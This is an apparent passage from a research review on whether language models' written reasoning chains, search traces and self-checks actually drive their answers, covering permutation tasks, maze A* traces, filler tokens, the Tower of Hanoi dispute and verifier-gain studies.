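Without written steps, the networks could still multiply fairly long lists of A5 elements. In one pass, they reliably computed the running product for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Accuracy collapsed on longer lists. These lengths are far more than one element per layer, as we would expect if the networks combined groups of neighbouring elements, although He and colleagues did not look for that procedure.

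Another result is harder to explain with the theory. The researchers trained four-layer networks to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. All of these networks stayed at chance, and only the full chain worked. The theorems permit a chain with half as many steps to work, since it still grows with the input and four layers are plainly enough to multiply two elements, so the failure must come from training.

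He and colleagues also gave the A5 task in words to openly available Qwen3 models. The prompt named each group element as an orientation, such as "Upright-North", and listed the effect of every rotation. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right on 62% of lists with four rotations, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. With no chain or with filler, no model was right on more than 3% of lists at any length.

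The TC0 bound cannot explain the failures on four rotations, because a two-layer network can learn to multiply eight elements in one pass. The large model evidently had not learned to do so with these names and tables. Without a chain, it also did about equally badly on the solvable groups, contrary to what He and colleagues expected. The experiment therefore supports the view that these models depend on written steps for this task, but it is only weak evidence about the TC0 bound.

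### Erasing and shuffling chains in mathematics problems

The ceiling is unknown for ordinary mathematics problems, but the same interventions can show whether a model uses its written steps. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested the largest, Qwen3-32B, on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American school competition. After each change to the written steps, they made the model answer immediately.

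Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is right. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and 0.69 on AIME 2025. Without their chains, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the most. These losses show that the written text helped the models reach answers they couldn't give in one pass. They don't measure how much serial work the problems require, for the same reason as with clock addition.

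Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045. One of the sentences usually stated the answer, and the model only had to find it, so this result does not show that the order of the argument is unimportant. Results from truncated chains support this explanation. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, the correct answer appeared in 38% of the shortened chains and the model was right on 33% of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 68% and 60%.

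Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of reordering the tokens. That explanation is doubtful, since sorting is in TC0. Another proof in the same paper shows why such a loss is hard to interpret. Two transformers can write identical chains for the A5 task and always answer correctly, yet when the tokens are shuffled, one keeps its full accuracy while the other falls almost to chance. The second reads a chain only if it is in the standard order, so its failure shows how it reads the chain but not what the chain contains.

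The pattern was similar in 19 versions of Qwen3 trained further by reinforcement learning, whether the reward depended on a correct answer or was random. He and colleagues excluded three other versions from the comparison because their forced answers did not depend on the chain, so their accuracy was the same under every intervention. Even in models that use their chains, these interventions cannot show whether the intermediate steps were valid. Experiments with corrupted search traces test this more directly.

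## Mazes and graph search: whether the written search does the searching

If a written search follows a known algorithm, a program can check every step, which it can't do for ordinary prose because readers can disagree about what a passage means and whether it follows from the one before. Researchers have therefore trained models to write out searches through mazes, then corrupted the searches in the training data to see whether the models' answers get worse.

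### A search written out

An example maze has three columns and three rows, with each cell written as (column, row). The start is (1,1), at the bottom left, and the goal is (3,3), at the top right. The centre cell, (2,2), and the bottom-right cell, (3,1), are walls. Moves go up, down, left or right.

A*, a standard search algorithm from 1968, keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet examined. For each one it stores the number of moves from the start and an estimate of the moves still needed, which is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. At every step it takes the open cell with the lowest total, closes it and opens its free neighbours. In this example it settles ties by taking the cell that it opened first:

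| Cell closed | Moves so far + estimate | Cells opened |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 + 4 | (2,1), (1,2) |
| (2,1) | 1 + 3 | none |
| (1,2) | 1 + 3 | (1,3) |
| (1,3) | 2 + 2 | (2,3) |
| (2,3) | 3 + 1 | (3,3) |
| (3,3) | 4 + 0 | goal reached |

The search closes (2,1) before finding that it is a dead end. Once it closes the goal, it traces back which cell led to which and gets the path (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3).

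The list of operations is the search trace. A trace is valid if every operation obeys the rules and the final path is the one the operations imply. The rules forbid opening a wall, for instance, or closing a cell that isn't open. The path is correct if each move leads to a neighbouring free cell and the last move reaches the goal. A trace that also opened the wall at (2,2) would be invalid, but the path printed after it could still be correct.

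In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each example contained the maze, an A* trace and the path. One model learned from mazes without loops, where only one route joins any two cells. Another learned from grids with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells, chosen at random.

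On 1,000 new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model gave a correct path for 80%, and 98% of those paths followed a valid trace. The random-wall model gave a correct path for 56%, and 19% of those paths followed an invalid trace. Correct paths followed invalid traces more often when the search was longer. A model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and about half of its correct paths on those mazes followed an invalid trace. In about 8% of the loop-free model's responses, the trace was valid but the model gave a different path from the one it had found.

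An invalid trace may still have helped the model, because a single bad operation among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. That operation could be harmless, such as opening a wall cell that the model never uses. To find out whether the content of the trace matters, the researchers had to change the training data.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training examples. Each maze kept its correct path but now came with a search through some other maze, from a different start to a different goal. They trained new models on these swapped traces and, for comparison, a model on loop-free mazes and paths with no traces at all. The table shows the share of correct paths on four of the five kinds of test maze:

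| Training mazes | Training traces | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | none | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Loop-free | correct | 80% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop-free | swapped | 83% | 53% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | correct | 41% | 20% | 62% | 56% |
| Random walls | swapped | 46% | 29% | 95% | 89% |

Swapping the traces barely lowered accuracy on mazes like those in training, and it raised accuracy by about 33 percentage points on mazes with random walls. Retraining that pair of models from different starting parameters gave 65% with correct traces and 87% with swapped ones. The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. Most of their traces closed a cell that was not open, often because the search did not begin at the start, and many others ran into a wall.

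Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy dropped when only some of the traces were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

Further training with a reward for correct paths raised the accuracy of all four models but did not fix the traces. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56% to 89% on its own kind of maze, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The loop-free model with correct traces improved without such a drop. The loop-free swapped model reached 99.5% on its own kind of maze without writing a single valid trace.

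The results differed when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the traces written as English sentences. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78% after training on paths alone, 77% with swapped traces and 99% with correct ones, so only the correct traces helped. Every correct path from the model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace. In the cave-like mazes, training on paths alone worked best. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, but they support the narrower conclusion that meaningless traces can help a network trained from scratch. It is unclear how far this carries over to pre-trained models.

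The length of a trace was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the maze. On loop-free mazes, the loop-free model wrote longer traces where A* needed more steps, but this relation disappeared on random walls. On empty grids, which are trivial for A* but were unlike anything in the training data, the model solved 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Tokens as room to compute

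A swapped trace describes another maze, so it is false as a record of the search. A trace therefore may not describe the search accurately, even when the answer after it is correct. But the tokens still had some use, since the loop-free model did far worse without any traces than with swapped ones.

An earlier experiment shows how meaningless tokens can help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. They inserted filler tokens, which carry no information about the list, between the question and the answer. The network learned the task only with the fillers. To check that it was using the extra positions, the researchers froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer fillers. Accuracy rose with the number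 of fillers available.

Filler tokens can help because a transformer computes something at every position, whatever token is there. A list of 14 items, the length used in that test, contains 364 possible triples. Each triple can be tested independently, so a network can spread the tests over many positions and combine the results at the end. But filler gave the networks of He and colleagues no advantage in tracking a long series of permutations, because it adds width to the computation but not depth.

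A swapped trace may have worked in a similar way. Its words were unrelated to the maze it was paired with in training, so training is unlikely to have taught the network to store results in them. The network could still compute something about the maze at each position in the trace. It could also read back the path as it wrote it, which gave it further steps in sequence. Valmeekam and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so this explanation is untested. They suggest another explanation, that the trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes an unfamiliar maze more like those in the training data.

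Researchers have started to measure the same gap in ordinary reasoning models. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) distinguish how strongly the tokens in a chain of thought affect the final answer from whether a verifier who reads the chain can reach an unambiguous answer. A swapped trace could score well on the first measure but would fail the second. Quanta Magazine describes a study in which cutting half of a model's reasoning text barely reduced its performance, perhaps only because the text was repetitive. But accuracy fell steeply when He and colleagues removed the second half of each chain on hard competition problems.

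### Teaching a search by example

In the maze experiments, a model could learn to solve a search problem without learning to write a sensible search. Training on written searches hardly helped with Patel's cryptarithms, which hide both the digits and the meaning of the operators.

Patel tried eleven ways of writing the search for the 30-billion-parameter model, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successful attempts, and none raised its accuracy above 7%. Three other models, with between 3 and 21 billion parameters, trained on the same material and solved between 1% and 4%, so the cause did not appear to be one model's design. Two much larger models, with 120 and 671 billion parameters, were prompted with the puzzles but not trained on the search, and solved 0 and 1 out of 20. These two results are weak evidence about large models, because the smaller of the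 two hit the 7,680-token limit every time, and with only 20 puzzles the other's true accuracy could be as high as about 24%.

In the most informative experiment, Patel gave the model the key that links symbols to digits. The experiment used 42 puzzles and only the 30-billion-parameter model. The whole key raised accuracy from 3% to 57%, but half the key raised it only to 5%. Finding the key was therefore the main obstacle, and half the key still left too much searching for the model to do. But the gain may not come entirely from removing the search. About a quarter of the original puzzles have more than one answer that fits the equations, and the full key would determine which answer is correct in some of them.

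Patel also concludes that the model could recognise a correct key but could not construct one, which is close to saying that it can check but cannot find. The evidence is that the right answer was among the model's eight highest-ranked candidates for 71% of the puzzles. This ranking does not show that the model could tell which of the eight was right, and its written verdicts on candidates were usually wrong.

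The winning competition entry, which Patel describes from the team's account, moved most of the search out of the text. The team computed in advance every way to read a single equation and sorted the results by the pattern of repeated symbols. Suppose an equation has the pattern AB + CC = CDD, where each letter is a different digit. If the operator means ordinary addition, only 89 + 11 = 100 fits. The team trained its model to memorise the candidates for every pattern. To solve a puzzle, the model recalled the candidates for each equation, started with the equation that had the fewest, and tested that equation's candidates against the others.

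This evidence comes closest to showing directly that a model can replace finding with checking, but the last stage was still a small depth-first search. The model tried a candidate, followed its consequences and dropped it if they contradicted another equation. The entry scored 92% across all nine kinds of puzzle, compared with 85% for the median team. Its method depends on a list of candidates short enough to memorise, which most search problems don't have.

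However, models can learn some other searches from written examples. Like the 3-SAT networks of Pan and colleagues, the loop-free maze model learned to write out a search. It produced a valid A* trace followed by a correct path for about 78% of new mazes of the kind it was trained on. Patel's results include a partial exception, a puzzle in which the model had to find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Training on traces Patel wrote left accuracy at about 5%, because they stated the rule without really showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

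One difference may be how much each trace records. An A* trace lists every open or closed cell, and Pan and colleagues' traces list every current assumption, so the next step follows from the text. When Patel's model had to write out the full cryptarithm search, it often repeated earlier attempts, and roughly two thirds of the traces hit the token limit. Shorter traces avoided the limit without improving accuracy, but they may have been short because they left out much of the search. It is unclear whether a fuller record and a larger limit would have been enough.

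### When training yields an algorithm

The examples a network is trained on can also affect whether it learns a general procedure. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simpler search problem in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Given a graph (a set of points with links between some of them), the network must determine whether a path joins each pair of points, without writing intermediate steps.

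In the first experiment, a two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 points was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, it got almost none completely right. The network had learned to use the number of links at each point as a shortcut for deciding whether two points are connected. This works in random graphs because two points with many links are usually connected. In the two chains, every point except the ends has exactly two links, so counting links cannot show whether two middle points are in the same chain.

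The network was large enough to do better. A correct procedure starts with the points that each point can reach in one step. If one point reaches a second, the second reaches a third and the third reaches a fourth, a layer can combine the three facts and record that the first reaches the fourth. The range triples with each layer, so two layers cover paths of up to 9 steps and three layers cover 27. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle every graph in which connected points are at most

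3^L

steps apart. They also proved that, if its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph with a distance of one step more. The longest path in a chain of ten points has 9 steps, so the failure on two chains was not a matter of capacity.

Their analysis of training explains the failure. The learned weights divide into a part that follows links and a part that uses only link counts. Examples within the network's range strengthen the first part and suppress the second. Examples beyond that range have the opposite effect, because following links can't reveal those connections, while the shortcut of using link counts guesses many of them correctly. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the network's range, both the simplified transformers and standard ones learned the procedure. Matching the training data to the network's depth reliably removed the shortcut, which mixing two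 kinds of training data had not done with BERT.

The remedy may be hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows their range on most tasks and their training text contains problems of every size. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* is also less encouraging. It found that trained networks learned to extend the set of reachable points layer by layer, but had more trouble learning this as the graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor letting the networks write out the search solved the problem.

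Reinforcement learning also depends on the range of examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model is given a starting point and a shuffled list of links that form two chains. The answer is the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If the chains are 4→9→2→7 and 5→1→8→3 and the start is 9, the answer is 7. The researchers proved that no transformer of fixed depth can always answer in a single step if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing one point after another, here 2 and then 7.

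Training rewarded the network only for reaching the right final point, so its steps did not have to make sense. A network that wandered back and forth along the correct chain would eventually earn the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if enough training examples start near the end, the network still learns the direct route, in which each written point is the next one in the chain. It then also solves cases with longer distances than those in training. Without these easy examples, it hardly learns anything even in an exponentially long time, because it almost never reaches the right answer by a route worth reinforcing.

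This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where rewarding only the answer left the traces meaningless or made them less valid, but the models had different starting points. The proof covers a one-layer network that can solve long cases only by writing useful steps. The swapped maze models already had a method that worked with meaningless text, and the reward strengthened it. A reward for correct answers favours whatever successful method the model can already use some of the time.

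### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about written searches concerns commercial reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) tested several of them on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves.

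The models solved small versions of the puzzle, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at 7 or 8 disks, and they failed on larger versions. They also wrote fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard. Many readers took these results as evidence that the models had been imitating reasoning.

Critics objected to the design because some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In River Crossing, pairs of characters must cross in a small boat under certain rules. A model's failure on an unsolvable puzzle is not evidence that it failed to search. The objection does not apply to the Hanoi puzzles, which all have solutions.

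The other objection was that the Hanoi test measured the ability to write out very long answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. It reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though it calls the test preliminary. The result shows that the models could state the procedure, whereas Apple's test required them to carry it out. It is weaker evidence that they could work out the procedure themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they could have recalled the program.

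Apple replied in its revised paper that the models failed well before they reached the output limit. With 10 disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with 8 disks it came after about 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. The output limit therefore does not explain the collapse at these sizes.

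Early mistakes are still compatible with a sound method. Suppose a model follows the right procedure but slips on one move in a hundred, at random. Its chance of a perfect solution would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model works in the same way throughout. On average, the first mistake would come at about the hundredth move.

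*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested an explanation of this kind. It asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula for small errors that accumulate. The same formula fitted another task whose prompt spelled out the algorithm. A good fit does not exclude other causes, and accumulating errors don't obviously explain why models write less on the hardest puzzles. But the collapse alone no longer supports the conclusion that the models lacked a method.

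The Tower of Hanoi also reveals little about finding as opposed to checking, because a player who knows the rule never has to try a move and take it back, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out. Satisfiability and graph colouring do require this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. The models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on satisfiability and colouring. This comparison depends on how the study set the difficulty levels, since level 5 of one task may not be as hard as level 5 of another. Even GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, was reliable only up to the fifth or sixth level on most tasks.

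Letting a model run programs improves its results considerably. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on evaluating logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both models' performance collapsed on deep circuits, although every response ran to completion. They stayed far more reliable when they could write and run code. With code, the model only has to describe the steps correctly, and a computer executes them without error.

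## Checking a proposed answer: whether models verify, and whether verifying is easier than solving

A search by trial and error needs a test for whether each candidate is a solution. Without a reliable test, the search may stop at a wrong answer or pass over a right one, as Patel's puzzle model did. If language models are better at checking answers than at finding them, the advantage should appear in this test. Researchers have looked for it inside networks and in models' judgements of proposed answers.

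### A check inside a network

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model that plays Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final equations. The trained model writes in a very regular format, with one attempt per line and a verdict at the end of each line. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it wrote "not 28" after 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

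Because of this regularity, the researchers knew where to look for the check. They trained a probe on the network's activations just before each verdict. At most layers, the probe predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would accept or reject the solution. They then looked for weights in the later layers that pushed the activations in the directions the probe had learned for accepting and rejecting. Many of these weights raised the scores of words such as "success" or "incorrect", in English or Chinese. Switching off the "success" weights made the model less certain, but it still accepted correct solutions, so these weights could not be the whole check.

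The missing part was in the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly they activated the "success" weights. When they removed three of them and tested the model on 300 problems it had originally solved, it almost always rejected its correct solutions and went on trying.

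The model therefore tests its attempts, in the sense that its verdict depends on the target. But since the prompt states the target, the test only has to compare the model's result with that number, and it doesn't check the arithmetic behind the result. In the paper's example, the model computed 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, and its verdict was right only because neither number equals the target, 28.

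The same parts exist to some extent in other models. In Qwen2.5-3B before the reinforcement learning, removing the 33 heads had a similar effect, but removing the three had less effect, which suggests that training concentrated a mechanism that was already there. In a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, the researchers had to remove 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually corrected itself a few words after rejecting a right solution. They do not claim to have found the full mechanism in any of these models, and they expect checks that rely on general knowledge to involve other components.

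### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested whether a model's checks are good enough to improve its answers. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query and tried again if it had found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were the Game of 24 (Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24), graph colouring, and planning in Blocksworld, where the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same planning domain by renaming its actions and conditions. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that never makes a mistake. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved:

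| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, says only right or wrong | Program checks 15 independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4's own checks made its results worse on three of the four tasks. When the program checked the answers instead, results improved on all four, even when GPT-4 received no feedback and just answered the same question 15 times. Detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where reporting the first error raised the result to 87%. Most of the improvement on the other tasks therefore came from many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one.

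To see why GPT-4's checks failed, the researchers measured its two kinds of error separately, first with a direct verdict and then with step-by-step reasoning before the verdict:

| Task | Direct: accepts wrong answers | Direct: rejects right answers | With steps: accepts wrong answers | With steps: rejects right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | under 1% | 4% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 11% | 60% |
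| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 8% | 24% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | under 1% | 97% | 3% | 73% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, so it kept discarding correct colourings and finished with a later, worse guess. It judged 72% of 500 colourings correctly, but 382 of them were wrong, so rejecting all 500 would have scored 76%. Its stated reasons were often false as well. For 72 of 100 correct colourings, it claimed that a line joined two points of the same colour when the graph contained no such line.

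A model can correctly reject an answer without checking it correctly. When GPT-4 judged random expressions in the Game of 24, 96% of its verdicts were right, but it calculated the value correctly only 49% of the time. Almost any miscalculation still leads to the right verdict here, because nearly every number differs from 24. Accepting a correct expression is harder, because the calculation has to come out at exactly 24.

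Stechly and colleagues suggest that Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval could explain these failures. If a model retrieves something similar from its training data, how well it checks will depend on how common similar checks are in that data, rather than on how few steps the check takes. The two versions of Blocksworld support this. They have the same rules and differ only in their names, yet GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans in one and 97% in the other. The names would not have affected a checker that applied the stated rules.

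The results with written steps limit the argument, because they show that even GPT-4 could carry out a real check when it wrote down the arithmetic. On the Game of 24, its verdicts became almost 99% accurate, and it solved 32% of the puzzles in a full run of the loop, compared with 38% when a program reported the value of each failed expression. Written steps helped much less in colouring, where a check must compare every line of the graph with a list of colours, and the full loop solved none of the problems. These results come from a model more than three years old and don't show how well current reasoning models check colourings.

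### Verifier gain

Later studies cover many more models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, from satisfiability and Sudoku to school mathematics and general knowledge. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement we can expect if a solver keeps answering until a checker accepts. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

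precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

and the verifier gain is the precision minus p. A little algebra turns this into

gain = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The gain from checking is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It shrinks towards zero as the solver approaches 100% accuracy, because few errors remain to catch. The formula for this gain predicted the actual improvement well in trials with up to ten attempts per problem.

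A made-up checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones shows how much depends on the solver:

| Solver's accuracy | Checker's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 6 points |

The gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, such as a different size of Llama, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones, and they were more likely to accept their own mistakes. In the Qwen models, extra training for reasoning reduced the gain from self-checks and raised the gain from checking other families.

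The paper offers two explanations. The first is that reasoning models already check themselves while they solve, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases may not reflect actual checking, since the maze experiments showed that the text a model writes need not be what produces its answer. The second explanation is that models favour solutions that resemble their own. When the checker and solver came from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers the more alike the two models' solutions were.

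Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so the factor 1 − p leaves little to gain, while the answers from other families include many by much weaker models. Weak models' mistakes are also easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The checkers caught a much smaller share of the errors made by stronger solvers. In one case, using GPT-4o to filter the answers closed about three quarters of the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one, because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove.

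### Why some studies find checking harder than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This is compatible with the positive verifier gains. In the last row of the made-up example, the solver is right 90% of the time and the checker 88%, so checking looks harder than solving, but using the checker still improves the answers.

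Comparing the two accuracies is misleading because they depend on different things. Solving accuracy depends on how many problems the model can do. Checking accuracy also depends on how many of the proposed answers are wrong, and a fixed reply may already score well. If 10% of answers are wrong, accepting everything is 90% accurate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score of the better fixed reply. With α as the share of proposed answers that are wrong,

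corrected score = checking accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

A checker that accepts every answer, or rejects every answer, then cannot score above zero. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues tested checkers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers wherever they could.

How a study scores a check can matter just as much. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave models each option of a multiple-choice question separately and counted the question as correct only if all the verdicts were right. By this measure, checking was about as hard as answering without options, and harder for small models. But the measure is strict, since a model that judges each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 60% of the time.

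Studies also differ in the type of error in the proposed answers. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models accept right answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and that they miss small errors in otherwise correct solutions. In colouring, GPT-4 was instead more reliable at rejecting wrong answers. Neither pattern holds for all models, so an average of the two error rates is more informative than overall accuracy. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also reports that models check more accurately when the prompt states explicit criteria, which is hard to explain if they can only compare an answer with something they remember.

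Zhou and colleagues found that checkers recognised right answers more often on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. They link the wrongful rejections to mistakes the checkers made in working out the problem themselves. A model that checks by solving the problem again and comparing answers will reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. It can check better than it solves only because, when both answers are wrong but differ, it still correctly rejects the proposed one.

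Recent work suggests that how well models verify depends heavily on the checker and how it is used. *Hard2Verify* (2026) tested 29 checkers on frontier models' step-by-step solutions to new, difficult mathematics questions, and found that most of the openly available checkers did worse than the commercial ones. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report leading results in coding, robotics and medicine with a model that gives finer scores than pass or fail, repeats each evaluation and judges each criterion separately. Some of the poor results above may therefore come from asking for a single yes or no.

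### Checking without being able to find

An experiment on Hamiltonian cycles gives the most direct evidence that a neural network can learn to check answers without learning to find them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a set of points that visits each point once and uses only existing lines between them. Suppose lines join 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 1 and 1 to 3. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 is a Hamiltonian cycle, but 1, 3, 2, 4 is not, because no line joins 2 to 4. Checking an order means looking up one line per step, while deciding whether any such cycle exists is NP-complete.

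Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of orders for the same network. One order in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle and the other was not. They used the model's own probabilities as the score:

score(order) = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a positive constant. On new networks, the trained model gave the true cycle the higher score in 99.3% of pairs. When the researchers asked it to write a cycle, it failed every time, even for networks from its training data.

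This may seem odd, because raising the score of a correct answer means raising the probability of writing it. The explanation is that the score measures a change in probability, and even a large relative change can leave the probability tiny. Suppose that the original model writes a correct cycle once in a billion attempts. If training makes every correct cycle ten times as probable and no incorrect order more probable, the scores separate them perfectly, but the model still writes a correct cycle only once in a hundred million attempts. Razin and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A model of this type can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of

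e^(δ/β)

The experiment also brings the two senses of verification, token scoring and solution testing, closer together. Dividing by the earlier probability removes much of the preference for ordinary text seen in the cipher tests, and the resulting ratio can depend on the lines of the network.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one small model trained for one task, and because ranking two orders is easier than accepting or rejecting one. A model that checked only some of the lines would still rank many pairs correctly. In the same paper, scores based on a model's own probabilities were often less reliable on paraphrased or translated answers than scores from a separate output trained for the purpose. A checker that uses the model's own probabilities may therefore react partly to wording, even when it also uses the content.

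### A test that left the answer in view

Solutions to mathematics problems are harder to test this way, because a model can judge the final answer without reading the steps. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* (2026) ran into this difficulty. It tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model not further trained to follow instructions, could tell sound solutions from corrupted ones on 51 AIME competition problems, none of which it could solve. The model failed by every pre-registered criterion, meaning every criterion fixed before the results came in. A follow-up with models of up to 72 billion parameters at first gave the same result.

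The original test could not detect whether a model had read the steps of a solution, because the usual way of corrupting a solution changes the steps but leaves the final answer the same. Four new tests fixed this flaw. Two of them found a difference between correct and incorrect solutions in every model and on every problem. All the Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 derivatives could also state the difference as an explicit yes or no, but the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 could not. After training on 1,000 examples of yes-or-no verdicts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model could do it too.

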